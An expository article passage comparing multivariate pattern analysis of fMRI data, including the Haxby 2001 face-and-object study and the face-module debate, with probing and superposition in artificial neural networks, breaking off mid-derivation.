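# Lessons for neural network interpretability from multivariate pattern analysis in neuroscience

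## Region averages, activity patterns and decoders

Multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) is a family of statistical methods for working out what a person is seeing or doing from the joint activity of many sites in the brain. Neuroscientists developed it mainly for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity throughout the brain while a person looks at pictures or performs a task. Before 2001, most fMRI studies measured a brain region's average response, whereas MVPA uses the pattern of activity across the region.

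Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside artificial neural networks, now apply very similar methods to image classifiers and language models. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) observe that in both brains and artificial networks, the activity profile of a single neuron is often not enough to understand how the system computes. Neuroscientists have used pattern methods for about fifteen years longer, and several of their conclusions went further than the data allowed.

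### What a voxel measures

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue, and records one number for each every second or two. Conventional voxels are 3 to 5 millimetres wide. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* estimates that a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres contains 16,000 to 24,000 neurons. At that density, a 3-millimetre cube holds roughly 430,000.

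The recorded number reflects the oxygen content of the blood, so it is called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Active neurons use more oxygen, and nearby vessels respond by delivering more blood. This brings in more oxygen than the neurons use, which leaves less oxygen-poor haemoglobin. Oxygen-poor haemoglobin weakens the signal, so the signal rises when there is less of it. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025), Epp, Castrillón and colleagues measured these steps separately during mental arithmetic. In the areas where the signal rose, blood flow increased by 6.5%, oxygen use by 3.1% and the BOLD signal itself by only 0.37%. The response is also slow, peaking about four to five seconds after the stimulus, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*.

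A voxel's value is therefore an indirect measure of what its neurons do. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, uses simultaneous scanning and electrode recordings in monkeys to argue that the signal reflects the input to an area and its local processing more than its output. In some recordings, the blood response stayed just as strong after the neurons had stopped firing. The signal may also fail to distinguish excitation from inhibition. Epp and colleagues report that oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to the signal in about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change. That figure is probably too high, because they classified voxels by the group median of a noisy estimate without requiring the change in oxygen use to be statistically reliable. Their data support the usual interpretation of signal increases fairly well, and mostly cast doubt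 on the interpretation of decreases.

### The region average and the voxel-wise test

A conventional study compares two conditions, such as looking at faces and looking at houses. The analyst uses the timetable of the experiment to calculate an expected signal for each condition, allowing for the delay of the blood response. The multiples of these signals that best fit the recording are the estimated responses. The difference between the responses, divided by its standard error, is a t value, which measures the size of the difference relative to the noise.

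Two procedures of this kind are called "univariate". For a *region average*, the analyst averages the recordings of all voxels in a region, selected by anatomy or by an earlier scan, and then compares the conditions once. For a *voxel-wise test*, or mass-univariate analysis, the analyst makes the same comparison separately at every voxel and maps the voxels whose t value exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be strict because so many voxels are tested. According to the lay account *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, a typical brain has about 150,000 voxels, so at the customary 5% level about 7,500 would pass by chance.

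In practice, the voxel-wise test is often closer to a test of local averages, because analysts usually smooth the data first. Smoothing replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average over its neighbourhood, typically using a bell-shaped kernel 4 to 8 millimetres wide. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini (2007), in *Analyzing for information, not activation, to exploit high-resolution fMRI*, explain that this was reasonable because cortical areas are much larger than voxels, so analysts looking for the activation of whole areas could treat fine-scale variation as noise. Smoothing made extended activations easier to detect, lowered the effective number of tests and helped to align brains that do not match at a fine scale. However, it also removes any information in the fine-scale variation before the analysis begins.

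### A two-voxel example

In a hypothetical experiment with two conditions, A and B, a region has two voxels. The noiseless responses, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Average | Voxel 1 minus voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Condition B | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |

If two voxels respond with (3, 1) in condition A and (1, 3) in condition B, the region average is 2 in both conditions, so comparing averages shows no difference. Smoothing that averages the two voxels also removes the difference, because both patterns become (2, 2). A weighted sum with weights (1, −1) gives 2 for condition A and −2 for condition B, so its sign identifies the condition.

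Unlike the region average, an unsmoothed voxel-wise test can detect the change, because each voxel differs by 2 units between the conditions. Whether it does depends on the noise. Suppose the noise in each voxel has standard deviation σ and is independent of the noise in the other. A single voxel then has a difference of 2 against noise of σ, while the weighted sum has a difference of 4 against noise of √2·σ, because independent noise adds up more slowly than the signal. The sum's ratio of difference to noise is therefore √2 times as high, a gain of about 41%. With n voxels that each change by the same amount, the ratio is √n times that of a single voxel, or ten times for a hundred voxels. Real voxels share some of their noise and differ in how much they respond, so √n is only a guide.

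Kriegeskorte and Bandettini built a larger simulation on the same principle, with a region of 113 voxels. The regional average hardly differed between the conditions. No single voxel differed significantly, even without correcting for the number of tests, but the difference was significant in a joint test of all 113 voxels.

The list (3, 1) is an *activation vector*. A region with N voxels yields a vector with N entries for each stimulus, and one can treat it as a point in a space with N dimensions. A *linear classifier* divides this space in two. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and chooses condition A if the sum exceeds a threshold:

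w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N > c

With weights (1, −1) and a threshold of 0, the boundary is the diagonal on which both voxels respond equally. A larger region has many more weights, which the analyst estimates from data. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini describe an intuitive method that weights each voxel by its t value for the difference between A and B. Voxels that respond more to A then get positive weights, those that respond more to B get negative weights, and those that respond similarly to both get weights near zero. The Fisher linear discriminant and the linear support vector machine are common alternatives that rest on different assumptions about the data.

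*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the simplest method, which uses no weights. This method splits the data in half and correlates the patterns from one half with those from the other. If the region distinguishes the conditions, two patterns from the same condition should correlate more strongly than two patterns from different conditions.

### Training data, test data and the searchlight

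A classifier's accuracy on the data used to fit its weights is not evidence that a region carries information about the labels. If the region has at least as many voxels as there are trials, some set of weights will almost always separate the trials perfectly, even if the labels are random. This is common in fMRI, where a single run (an uninterrupted stretch of scanning) rarely contains more than about 100 separate events. Analysts therefore fit the weights on one part of the data, the training set, and measure accuracy on another part, the test set.

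*Cross-validation* makes fuller use of scarce data. With four runs, the analyst trains the classifier on three and tests it on the fourth, repeats this until every run has served once as the test set, and averages the four accuracies. Guessing between two equally frequent conditions gives 50% on average, so the analyst tests whether the mean accuracy exceeds 50% by more than chance would explain. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini point out that a classifier based on a wrong assumption about the data will do worse on the test set, so the error tends to hide a real effect rather than create a false one. This holds only if the test data are independent of the training data.

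The analyses so far used a region chosen in advance. The *searchlight* removes the need to choose one by repeating the same pattern analysis in a small sphere around every voxel of the brain. In the version Kriegeskorte and Bandettini illustrate, the sphere has a radius of 4 millimetres and contains 33 voxels, each 2 millimetres wide. The analyst records each result at the centre of its sphere, which produces a map of where local patterns distinguish the conditions.

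They also give a simple recipe that shows the contrast with conventional mapping. It computes an unsmoothed map of t values, squares each value, and only then smooths the map. In the two-voxel example, the differences between A and B are +2 and −2. Smoothing them first gives zero, whereas squaring them first gives 4 and 4, which smoothing leaves unchanged.

Each value on a searchlight map is computed from a whole sphere of voxels, so the voxel at the centre may contribute nothing to a high value. The method also misses information that is spread more widely than the sphere. According to *Multivariate spatial feature selection in fMRI*, models of whole regions or the whole brain consistently outperform searchlights for diffuse representations such as those of emotions.

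Researchers still use univariate and multivariate analysis together. Pamplona, Sulzer and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of kinematic features of passive finger movement*, reanalysed scans of 41 people taken while a robot moved their thumb and index finger over varying distances, at varying speeds and in two directions. They smoothed the data for the voxel-wise test but not for MVPA. MVPA was generally more sensitive and found information about the movements in a broader set of regions. The voxel-wise test showed that sensorimotor areas responded more when the fingers opened than when they closed, which classification accuracy could not have shown because it does not give the sign of an effect.

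### Encoding models and decoding models

A *decoding model*, or decoder, predicts a property of the stimulus from the activation vector, while an *encoding model* predicts the activity from properties of the stimulus. In the two-voxel example, let s be +1 for condition A and −1 for condition B. The encoding model is then x₁ = 2 + s and x₂ = 2 − s, and the decoding model is s = (x₁ − x₂)/2.

Decoding and encoding measure different things, as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*. A decoder shows whether a property can be predicted from the activity, whatever else the activity may reflect, while an encoder shows how much of the variation in the activity the property accounts for. A property can therefore be perfectly decodable and still account for very little of the variation in a region's activity.

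The word "prediction" can mislead, because the stimulus comes before the brain activity and causes it. A decoder infers the stimulus from its effect, which Kriegeskorte and Bandettini compare to inferring rain from a puddle. They conclude that any significant difference in activity between two conditions, including one from an ordinary t test, already implies that one could guess the condition from the activity with better than chance accuracy. Decoding as such therefore demonstrates a statistical dependency, as older methods did. MVPA adds the joint use of many voxels.

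### Layers, units and probes

An artificial neural network processes its input in a series of *layers*. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, usually by taking weighted sums and applying a simple nonlinear function. Each position in the list is a *unit*, and the whole list is the layer's *activation vector* for that input. A language model produces one such vector at every layer for each word or word fragment in the text.

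Once the activity is in this form, the methods above apply almost unchanged. An interpretability researcher collects activation vectors for many sentences, labels each sentence with a property, such as its language, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the vector. In machine learning, this decoder is called a *probe*. Ivanova and colleagues trace the idea to neuroscience and name four research groups that brought it to artificial networks in 2016. One of them, Alain and Bengio, trained linear classifiers on successive layers of object recognition networks and found that the categories became gradually easier to separate in deeper layers.

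Some things change in the move from brain to network. A voxel measures the pooled activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons through a slow, noisy blood response, whereas software can read every unit exactly and as often as the researcher likes. The searchlight has no obvious counterpart in a language model, because the order of the units in a layer is usually arbitrary, so a unit has no meaningful neighbours. A layer may also store more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*, so the number of units does not limit the number of features in any simple way.

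Decoding was already an established practice in neuroscience when probes appeared in machine learning in 2016. Haxby and colleagues published their correlations of activity patterns in visual cortex in 2001. Two groups decoded the orientation of striped patterns in 2005, and Kriegeskorte, Goebel and Bandettini introduced the searchlight in 2006. Representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by the distances between their responses, followed in 2008.

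It was also unsettled how to interpret decoding results. Ritchie and colleagues use the term "decoder's dictum" for the inference that if information can be decoded from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence of what those patterns represent. They consider the inference widespread and false. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini had already conceded in 2007 that it never strictly holds, because the information might play no functional role in the system.

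The finger study is an ordinary example of this problem. Longer movements take more time at a given speed, so a classifier trained to recognise distance could have succeeded by detecting duration. Pamplona and colleagues had to adjust for this before they could interpret their results. Similarly, in the two-voxel region, the weights (1, −1) identify the condition every time, but this does not establish which difference between A and B the voxels respond to, or whether any other part of the brain uses it.

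## Distributed codes in visual cortex

A classifier that combines many voxels does not show that the brain distributes information across them. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) set out to show that the brain does distribute information about pictures of faces and objects in this way. Their study was the first demonstration of MVPA, and it contributed to a dispute over whether visual cortex contains specialised modules.

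### Local, sparse and distributed codes

In a *local code*, each content has its own units or voxels, which carry nothing else. In a *distributed code*, a pattern over many units or voxels carries each content, and each unit or voxel helps carry several contents. In a *sparse code*, which falls between the two, only a few units respond to any one content, but a unit may respond to more than one.

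A distributed code can represent far more contents than a local one. With 100 units that are either on or off, a strictly local code can represent 100 contents. A code that turns on 10 of the 100 units for each content has about 17 trillion possible combinations, although noise would make many of them impossible to tell apart. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Visual Recognition Study that Led to New fMRI Analysis Technique* (2013), Haxby made a similar argument in 2012 when he wrote that a dedicated region for every category "didn't seem possible", because there are too many ways to categorise faces and objects.

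Discarding the voxels that respond most strongly should also have a different effect under each code. The following hypothetical region has four voxels, each responding most to a different category.

| | Prefers faces | Prefers houses | Prefers shoes | Prefers chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local code, viewing a face | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local code, viewing a house | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Distributed code, viewing a face | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
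| Distributed code, viewing a house | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the analyst tries to tell faces from houses after discarding the voxels that prefer either category. Under the local code, the remaining two voxels respond with (1, 1) to both pictures, so accuracy should fall to chance. Under the distributed code, they respond with (3, 1) to the face and (1, 3) to the house, so accuracy should hardly change. The analyst has to discard both sets because the house-preferring voxels alone would separate the two categories even under a local code.

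If the code is sparse, accuracy should drop, but the size of the drop depends on how many of the few active voxels respond more to some other category and so are not removed.

### Three models of ventral temporal cortex

Ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain's temporal lobe, is part of the pathway that supports object recognition. By 2001, fMRI studies had found two strongly selective areas there. The fusiform face area (FFA) responds more to faces than to other objects, and the parahippocampal place area (PPA) responds more to places. Haxby and colleagues distinguished three models of this cortex.

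On the *category module* account, the cortex contains a limited number of areas, each specialised for representing one category. The FFA would be the module for faces and the PPA the module for places.

On the *process module* account, areas specialise in kinds of processing, so the FFA would serve expert recognition of individual members of any category, including faces. Later evidence went against this view. *The fusiform face area subserves face perception, not generic within-category identification* (2004) reported that FFA activity correlated from trial to trial with people's success at detecting faces and identifying specific ones.

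Haxby and colleagues preferred a model called *object form topography*. In this model, ventral temporal cortex contains a map of attributes of visual form, and each face or object evokes its own pattern over a wide area of it. Weak responses carry information as well as strong ones. They compared this to colour vision, where a hue that strongly excites red-green neurons can look closer to orange or to violet depending on a small response in yellow-blue neurons. Of the three models, only this one explains how categories without a known area, such as shoes or bottles, could each produce a distinct pattern.

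### The 2001 experiment

Six people viewed grey-scale pictures from eight categories: faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled images. They had to detect repetitions, which showed the same face or object from a different angle, except in the scrambled images. Each person completed 12 runs, each with one 24-second block per category and 12 seconds of rest between blocks.

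Haxby and colleagues did not smooth the data. They kept only the voxels in ventral temporal cortex whose responses differed significantly between categories, which filled 22.9 cubic centimetres on average. They estimated each voxel's response to each category twice, once from the even-numbered runs and once from the odd-numbered runs. They subtracted the voxel's mean response over all categories from each estimate. Without this step, most patterns would correlate with each other, because some voxels respond strongly to any picture.

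They then correlated the patterns from the two halves. An identification counted as correct if, for example, the even-run pattern for chairs correlated more strongly with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the one for shoes. Each pair of categories allows four such comparisons, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Accuracy was 96%, with no errors for faces, houses or scrambled pictures. In a harder version, the pattern for a category had to match its counterpart better than it matched any of the other seven. Accuracy in the harder version was 83%, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and ranged from 67% for bottles and scissors to 100% for faces, houses and scrambled pictures.

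### The exclusion test

High accuracy over the whole region is compatible with a local code, since the voxels that prefer faces could be doing all the work for faces. Haxby and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without them:

1. For each voxel, they found the category with the largest response, separately for the even and the odd runs.
2. For each pair of categories, such as faces and houses, they discarded every voxel that had responded most to either category in either half of the data.
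3. They correlated the patterns over the remaining voxels and scored the comparisons as before.

The discarded voxels differed from pair to pair, and on average about two thirds of the volume remained. Accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%. In another analysis, Haxby and colleagues kept only the voxels that responded most to one category or group of categories.

| Voxels analysed | Volume (cm³) | Mean accuracy | Faces | Houses | Shoes |
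|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All category-sensitive voxels | 22.9 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Without voxels preferring either category | 15.4 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Only face-preferring | 3.1 | 83% | 94% | 99% | 70% |
| Only cat-preferring | 2.6 | 85% | 96% | 96% | 76% |
| Only house-preferring | 9.6 | 93% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Only preferring small man-made objects | 6.9 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

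A pure face module, which responded identically to everything except faces, would still score above 50%. If it separated faces perfectly from each of the other seven categories (7 of the 28 pairs) and performed at chance on the remaining pairs, its overall accuracy would be 62.5%. The 83% observed in face-preferring cortex is well above this baseline, so the region does distinguish some non-face categories from each other. The evidence is weak for shoes, where the module would score about 57% and the observed 70% did not differ significantly even from 50%. A single graded preference, such as for face-like pictures, could also raise the overall score above 62.5% without any richer code.

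The exclusion test rules out a strictly local code at the scale of voxels, in which the voxels that respond most to a category hold all the information about it. Haxby and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. Because fMRI blurs the signal, the strong response of face-preferring voxels might have spilled over into their neighbours, so they discarded the neighbouring voxels too. This removed 58% of the voxels on average, and accuracy was still 92%. To check whether the patterns reflected simple properties of the photographs, such as brightness or contrast, they reanalysed an earlier experiment with photographs and line drawings of faces, houses and chairs. They could identify the category in one format from patterns evoked by the other with 96% accuracy, even without the voxels that preferred either of the categories being compared.

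The test removes a voxel only if it responded most strongly to one of the categories being compared. A voxel that responds most strongly to cats and almost as strongly to faces stays in the analysis of faces and houses, so much face-related activity can survive the exclusion. Because each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, the face-preferring region might also contain sites that respond only to faces, interleaved with sites that do not, as Haxby and colleagues acknowledged.

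The experiment compared categories, so it does not show how the brain distinguishes one face from another. It also does not explain *prosopagnosia*, in which a person loses the ability to recognise individual faces after brain damage. Haxby and colleagues raised this problem, but pointed out that the lesions that cause prosopagnosia tend to be large and that nobody had shown that damage to the small face-preferring region was critical. Other methods, such as electrical stimulation of face areas, are needed to test whether the brain uses the weak responses.

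The 2001 paper was inconsistent about what its results implied for specialised modules. Its discussion suggests that areas such as the FFA are not dedicated to faces alone, but according to an endnote, models with specialised regions are "not inconsistent" with a coexisting architecture that distinguishes all categories. By 2013, the Cognitive Neuroscience Society was reporting that Haxby described the result as the discovery that visual cortex has no specialised patches that process only one category. That conclusion is stronger than the exclusion test supports.

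### The case for a face module

Spiridon and Kanwisher (2002), in *How distributed is visual category information in human occipito-temporal cortex?*, ran a very similar study and reached the opposite conclusion. Cowell and Cottrell (2013), in *What Evidence Supports Special Processing for Faces?*, describe that study's design and results in detail.

Both halves of the 2001 data came from the same pictures, so Spiridon and Kanwisher were concerned that a match might reflect a reliable response to particular images. They divided their own data in three ways, with the two halves coming from identical images, different views of the same objects, or different objects of the same category. Accuracy was 96% overall and did not differ significantly between the three. Removing the face-selective or house-selective voxels made little difference, so the two groups agreed that category information is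 widespread.

Spiridon and Kanwisher disagreed because of a further test. For each category, they took the 30 most selective voxels, wherever these lay in the cortex, and measured how well each set identified each category. When they scored the non-preferred categories, they left out comparisons with the preferred one, which avoids the inflated baseline described above. The face-selective voxels identified faces better than they identified anything else, but no other set had this advantage for its own category. The shoe-selective voxels, for example, were no better at identifying shoes than at identifying other objects. They took this as evidence of neurons specialised for faces.

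This test addresses the disagreement more directly than the exclusion test because it compares how much information a region carries about different categories. A region can carry some information about shoes and still be much more useful for recognising faces.

### Two reanalyses of the 2001 data

Haxby, who favored the distributed account, co-authored both of the following reanalyses. In *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004) replaced the correlations with a neural network classifier, which reached 83% accuracy on held-out data. They then measured how sensitive its output was to each voxel. They found that largely the same voxels contributed to identifying every category, and found no evidence of a local representation of any single category.

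This goes further than the exclusion test because it directly concerns the overlap between categories. However, the sensitivity analysis shows only which voxels the classifier relied on. Training a classifier to separate eight categories favors any voxel that helps with several of them, whatever that voxel's role in the brain.

In *Partially Distributed Representations of Objects and Faces in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, O'Toole, Jiang and colleagues (2005) asked why some categories are easier to separate than others. They trained one classifier on brain patterns and an identical one on a representation of the pictures themselves. The two classifiers tended to confuse the same categories. They concluded that categories with similar visual attributes share neural structure.

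The term "partially distributed" is useful because it allows for a code between separate modules and a fully shared code. If overlap between brain patterns follows overlap between the pictures, a visually unusual category will have a more separate pattern than a visually ordinary one. Faces are visually unusual, which affects how we should interpret Spiridon and Kanwisher's result.

### Positions since 2024

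The view that category-selective regions are distinctive, independent functional modules remains prominent, as *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) describes. Supporters of this view point out that such regions exist for only a few kinds of picture, including faces, bodies and scenes, which may have been particularly important for survival. Most of the recent work described here nevertheless tries to combine regional preferences with a distributed code.

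Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, argue that the sharp boundary around face selectivity partly results from testing too few kinds of picture. Using a public fMRI dataset covering 720 object concepts, they averaged a face-selective region's responses to nine face concepts and to nine object concepts, and found the classic large difference between the two. When they plotted the responses to all 720 concepts in order of size, the responses declined gradually, with no visible step between faces and everything else. The ten strongest responses were to animals and body parts as well as faces.

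They propose a code that is "both widely distributed and locally sparse". Each dimension extends over much of visual cortex, but only a few dimensions matter at any one place. On this view, a face-selective region is a place where the dimensions relevant to social interaction dominate, and the two positions in the old dispute may be compatible. They acknowledge that their data came from a single task, and the distribution might differ if people did something else with the pictures.

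van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, reach a similar position by a different method. They analysed four people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs in a high-resolution scanner. For each area, they arranged the responses in a table X, with a row for each image and a column for each voxel, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

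X ≈ W × H

Each column of W gives the strength of one dimension for every image, and the matching row of H gives the weight of that dimension in every voxel. No entry can be negative, so the contributions to a voxel's response add up and cannot cancel each other.

Eight dimensions in the FFA and ten in the PPA were consistent across the four people. The most consistent ones in the FFA concerned faces, and others concerned bodies, animals, food and text. The eight FFA dimensions explained about a third of the variance in the area's responses. The most face-selective voxels did not depend on clearly fewer dimensions than the rest, although the correlation in the FFA (0.23, p = 0.06) is compatible with a modest tendency to do so. Within the FFA, dimensions formed separate clusters, and many of them also appeared elsewhere in visual cortex.

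Electrode recordings, which do not rely on the indirect blood signal, also show both clustering and spread. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (2025) found that sites responding to face-like objects clustered in a narrow strip of the lower visual cortex and were spread along it. The vast majority of these sites also responded selectively to real human faces.

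A region's preference can also arise from activity elsewhere in the cortex. *Distributed network flows generate localized category selectivity in human visual cortex* (2024) modelled the FFA's responses from activity across the whole cortex, using each region's connections with the FFA, estimated while people were at rest. The model accounted for most of the FFA's selectivity for faces. This shows that distributed input would be enough to produce much of the preference, but the FFA may still add something of its own.

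*A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (2025) gives another way to explain a preference without a dedicated module. It describes primate face regions as parts of a general *object space*, whose two axes are the main directions of variation in one layer of an artificial image classifier. Faces occupy one sector of this space, and fruits and animals occupy others. Neurons tuned to the face sector look specialised for faces, although they follow the same scheme as those tuned to other sectors.

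Researchers on both sides could accept most of these findings but would still disagree about whether face regions have their own mechanisms and whether they serve functions that other regions don't.

### A network without a face module

Cowell and Cottrell tested whether the fMRI evidence requires a face module. They built an artificial network without one, gave it the pictures from the 2001 study, and ran both groups' analyses on its activity.

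The network first passes each picture through filters that respond to edges of different orientations and sizes, much as early visual cortex does. This gives 40,960 numbers per picture, which a standard statistical method then reduces to 20. These 20 numbers are the input to a *self-organising map*, a square grid of between 40 × 40 and 70 × 70 units. Each unit has 20 weights, one for each input. For every training picture, the unit with the strongest response and its neighbours on the grid shift their weights towards the input:

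new weight = old weight + f(d) × (input − old weight), where f(d) = η × exp(−(d/G)²)

Here d is a unit's distance from the most active unit, η is the learning rate, and G sets the width of the neighbourhood. The closest units change most and distant ones hardly at all, so neighbouring units come to respond to similar pictures. The rule is the same for every picture and does not use category labels, which served only to determine when to stop training.

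Cowell and Cottrell trained 100 such networks on faces, houses, chairs, bottles, scissors and shoes. They treated each unit of the grid as a voxel. Because the network has no noise, the original scoring method gave 100% almost everywhere. They therefore replaced the all-or-nothing comparison with a graded score:

score = exp(2r₁) / (exp(2r₁) + exp(2r₂))

In this formula, r₁ is the correlation within a category and r₂ is the correlation between categories. If r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 0, the score is 88%. The percentages therefore cannot be compared directly with those from the brain, and only the pattern of results matters.

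Cowell and Cottrell's average accuracy was 85.0% with all category-sensitive units, 85.2% after they excluded the units that preferred either category, and 81.0% with only face-preferring units. This pattern matched the 2001 study. They then repeated Spiridon and Kanwisher's test with the 30 most selective units for each category.

| 30 units most selective for | Accuracy for that category | Highest accuracy for another category |
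|---|---|---|
| Faces | 85.4% | 81.2% (bottles) |
| Houses | 81.8% | 82.9% (chairs) |
| Chairs | 76.5% | 84.9% (houses) |
| Bottles | 79.0% | 82.3% (faces) |
| Scissors | 76.5% | 83.6% (bottles) |
| Shoes | 69.3% | 85.0% (bottles) |

As in the brain, only the face-selective units were best at their own category. Cowell and Cottrell traced this to the photographs of faces, which resemble each other and look unlike the other objects. As a result, the patterns for faces in the face-selective units had little in common with the patterns for anything else. Scissors and shoes, by contrast, activated many of the same units. A cluster analysis of individual pictures showed the same difference. In the face-selective units, the smallest cluster containing all eight sampled faces was 68% faces on average. For the other categories, the equivalent figure was 18% to 24%.

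The network had no face module in the sense that neither its architecture nor its learning rule treated faces differently. After training, the grid still contained a patch of units that preferred faces, which a standard fMRI comparison would have labelled a face area. A face-preferring patch with a special advantage for faces is therefore not evidence of a special mechanism.

Cowell and Cottrell acknowledge that the simulation does not refute the modular view, but they argue that the similarity of the pictures is a simpler explanation. That is a reasonable default, but the brain may contain a face module even if these data do not require one. The network is also much simpler than visual cortex. It did not reproduce the finding that far more voxels prefer faces and houses than other objects, and it lacked people's lifelong practice at telling faces apart.

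Comparing selective units in artificial networks with selective voxels also requires caution. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) applied a standard fMRI test for category selectivity to 35 networks and found systematic differences from human visual cortex. These differences don't undermine Cowell and Cottrell's argument, which requires only one system that produces the same results without a face module. Much more evidence would be needed to claim that the brain forms its face areas in the same way as the network.

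### Widespread information and specialised regions

The exclusion test and the 30-voxel test both measure where an analyst can recover category information. But the theories disagree about how regions process faces and what those regions contribute to recognition, so each theory can accommodate both results.

If the brain has a specialised face region, the surrounding cortex still receives visual input that differs between faces and houses, so an analyst could exclude the face region and identify both categories almost as well as before. Shoes and chairs could still evoke different patterns inside the region, since even a face detector may respond slightly more to some objects than to others. If the brain instead has only a continuous map of visual form, faces would still have an advantage in the voxels that prefer them because of how faces look, as they did in Cowell and Cottrell's network.

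The 2001 data also show that knowing where information is located does little to narrow the choice between theories. Identification was 94% correct in lateral temporal cortex and 92% correct in ventrolateral occipital cortex, close to the 96% in ventral temporal cortex, the region the theories were about. Haxby and colleagues suggested that these areas encode different aspects of the same categories, such as form and typical motion, so areas with similar accuracies may have different functions.

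Neither fMRI study controlled how similar the pictures were within and between categories. Cowell and Cottrell's results suggest improving the experiments by matching faces and a comparison category on both kinds of similarity. Any remaining advantage for faces would then be harder to attribute to the images.

The same ambiguity arises in artificial networks. A researcher might find the units that respond most to French text, leave them out, and train a probe on the rest of the layer. If the probe still recognises French, the layer holds that information in more than one place. But the omitted units may still be the only ones that later layers use to produce French. The researcher can check this by setting those units to zero while the network runs and observing its output. Haxby and colleagues could only leave voxels out of a calculation, while their subjects' face-preferring cortex went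 on working.

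## Superposition and how it differs from a distributed code

In a distributed code, each feature affects several units, but this does not determine how many features the units can represent at the same time. For example, there are 17 trillion patterns that turn on 10 of 100 units, but they can represent 17 trillion different things only if one is present at a time. A sentence can be in French, be a question and mention a dog, and the patterns for these features then add up in the same units.

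In a 2022 study of toy models (very small networks), Elhage and colleagues developed the idea of *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. They argued that superposition explains why some units respond to several unrelated features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory and experiments that followed.

### Features as directions

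The toy models start from d features with values f₁ to f_d, and a layer with m units. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of m numbers. The layer's activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d = Wf

The feature directions are the columns of the table W. In superposition, W has more columns than h has entries, so d is greater than m.

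The simplest way to read feature i is to take a weighted sum of the units, using the feature's own direction as the weights. If every direction has length 1, the result is:

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all other features j

The second term is *interference*. The product wᵢ · wⱼ measures the overlap between two directions. It is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. At most m directions can all be at right angles to one another in m dimensions, so some must overlap when d is greater than m. The squared overlaps then sum to at least d(d − m)/m over all ordered pairs.

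A decoder can read overlapping features without interference by using weights that differ from the features' own directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. The weights (1, −0.75) give 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the weights (0, 1.25) do the reverse. In m dimensions, such weights exist for up to m features, as long as no direction is a weighted sum of the others. With more than m features, no set of linear readouts can remove all the interference.

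Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition with two conditions. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover all of them to a stated accuracy, measured by the share of each feature's variance that the decoder explains (R²). A set with fewer features than dimensions can meet both conditions, so they separately count the recovered features per dimension. This count cannot exceed one if the features' directions are all at right angles.

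Elhage and colleagues trained their networks to compress the feature values into h and then reconstruct them using a *rectifier* (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training gave some features a dimension of their own, placed others along shared directions and dropped the rest, depending on how often the features were active and how important they were. The shared directions often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) later derived upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error of similar networks when features are very rarely active.

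### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single unit:

h = f₁ − f₂

Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, and the rectified estimate is h when h is positive and 0 otherwise. The table shows both estimates for p = 0.1.

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Probability | Linear estimate of f₁ | Rectified estimate of f₁ |
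|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 81% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 9% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.1 | 0 |

The linear estimate explains exactly half of the variance of f₁, whatever the value of p. Both features contribute equally to the variance of h, and a weighted sum cannot separate their contributions. The rectified estimate is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), so the share explained is:

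R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

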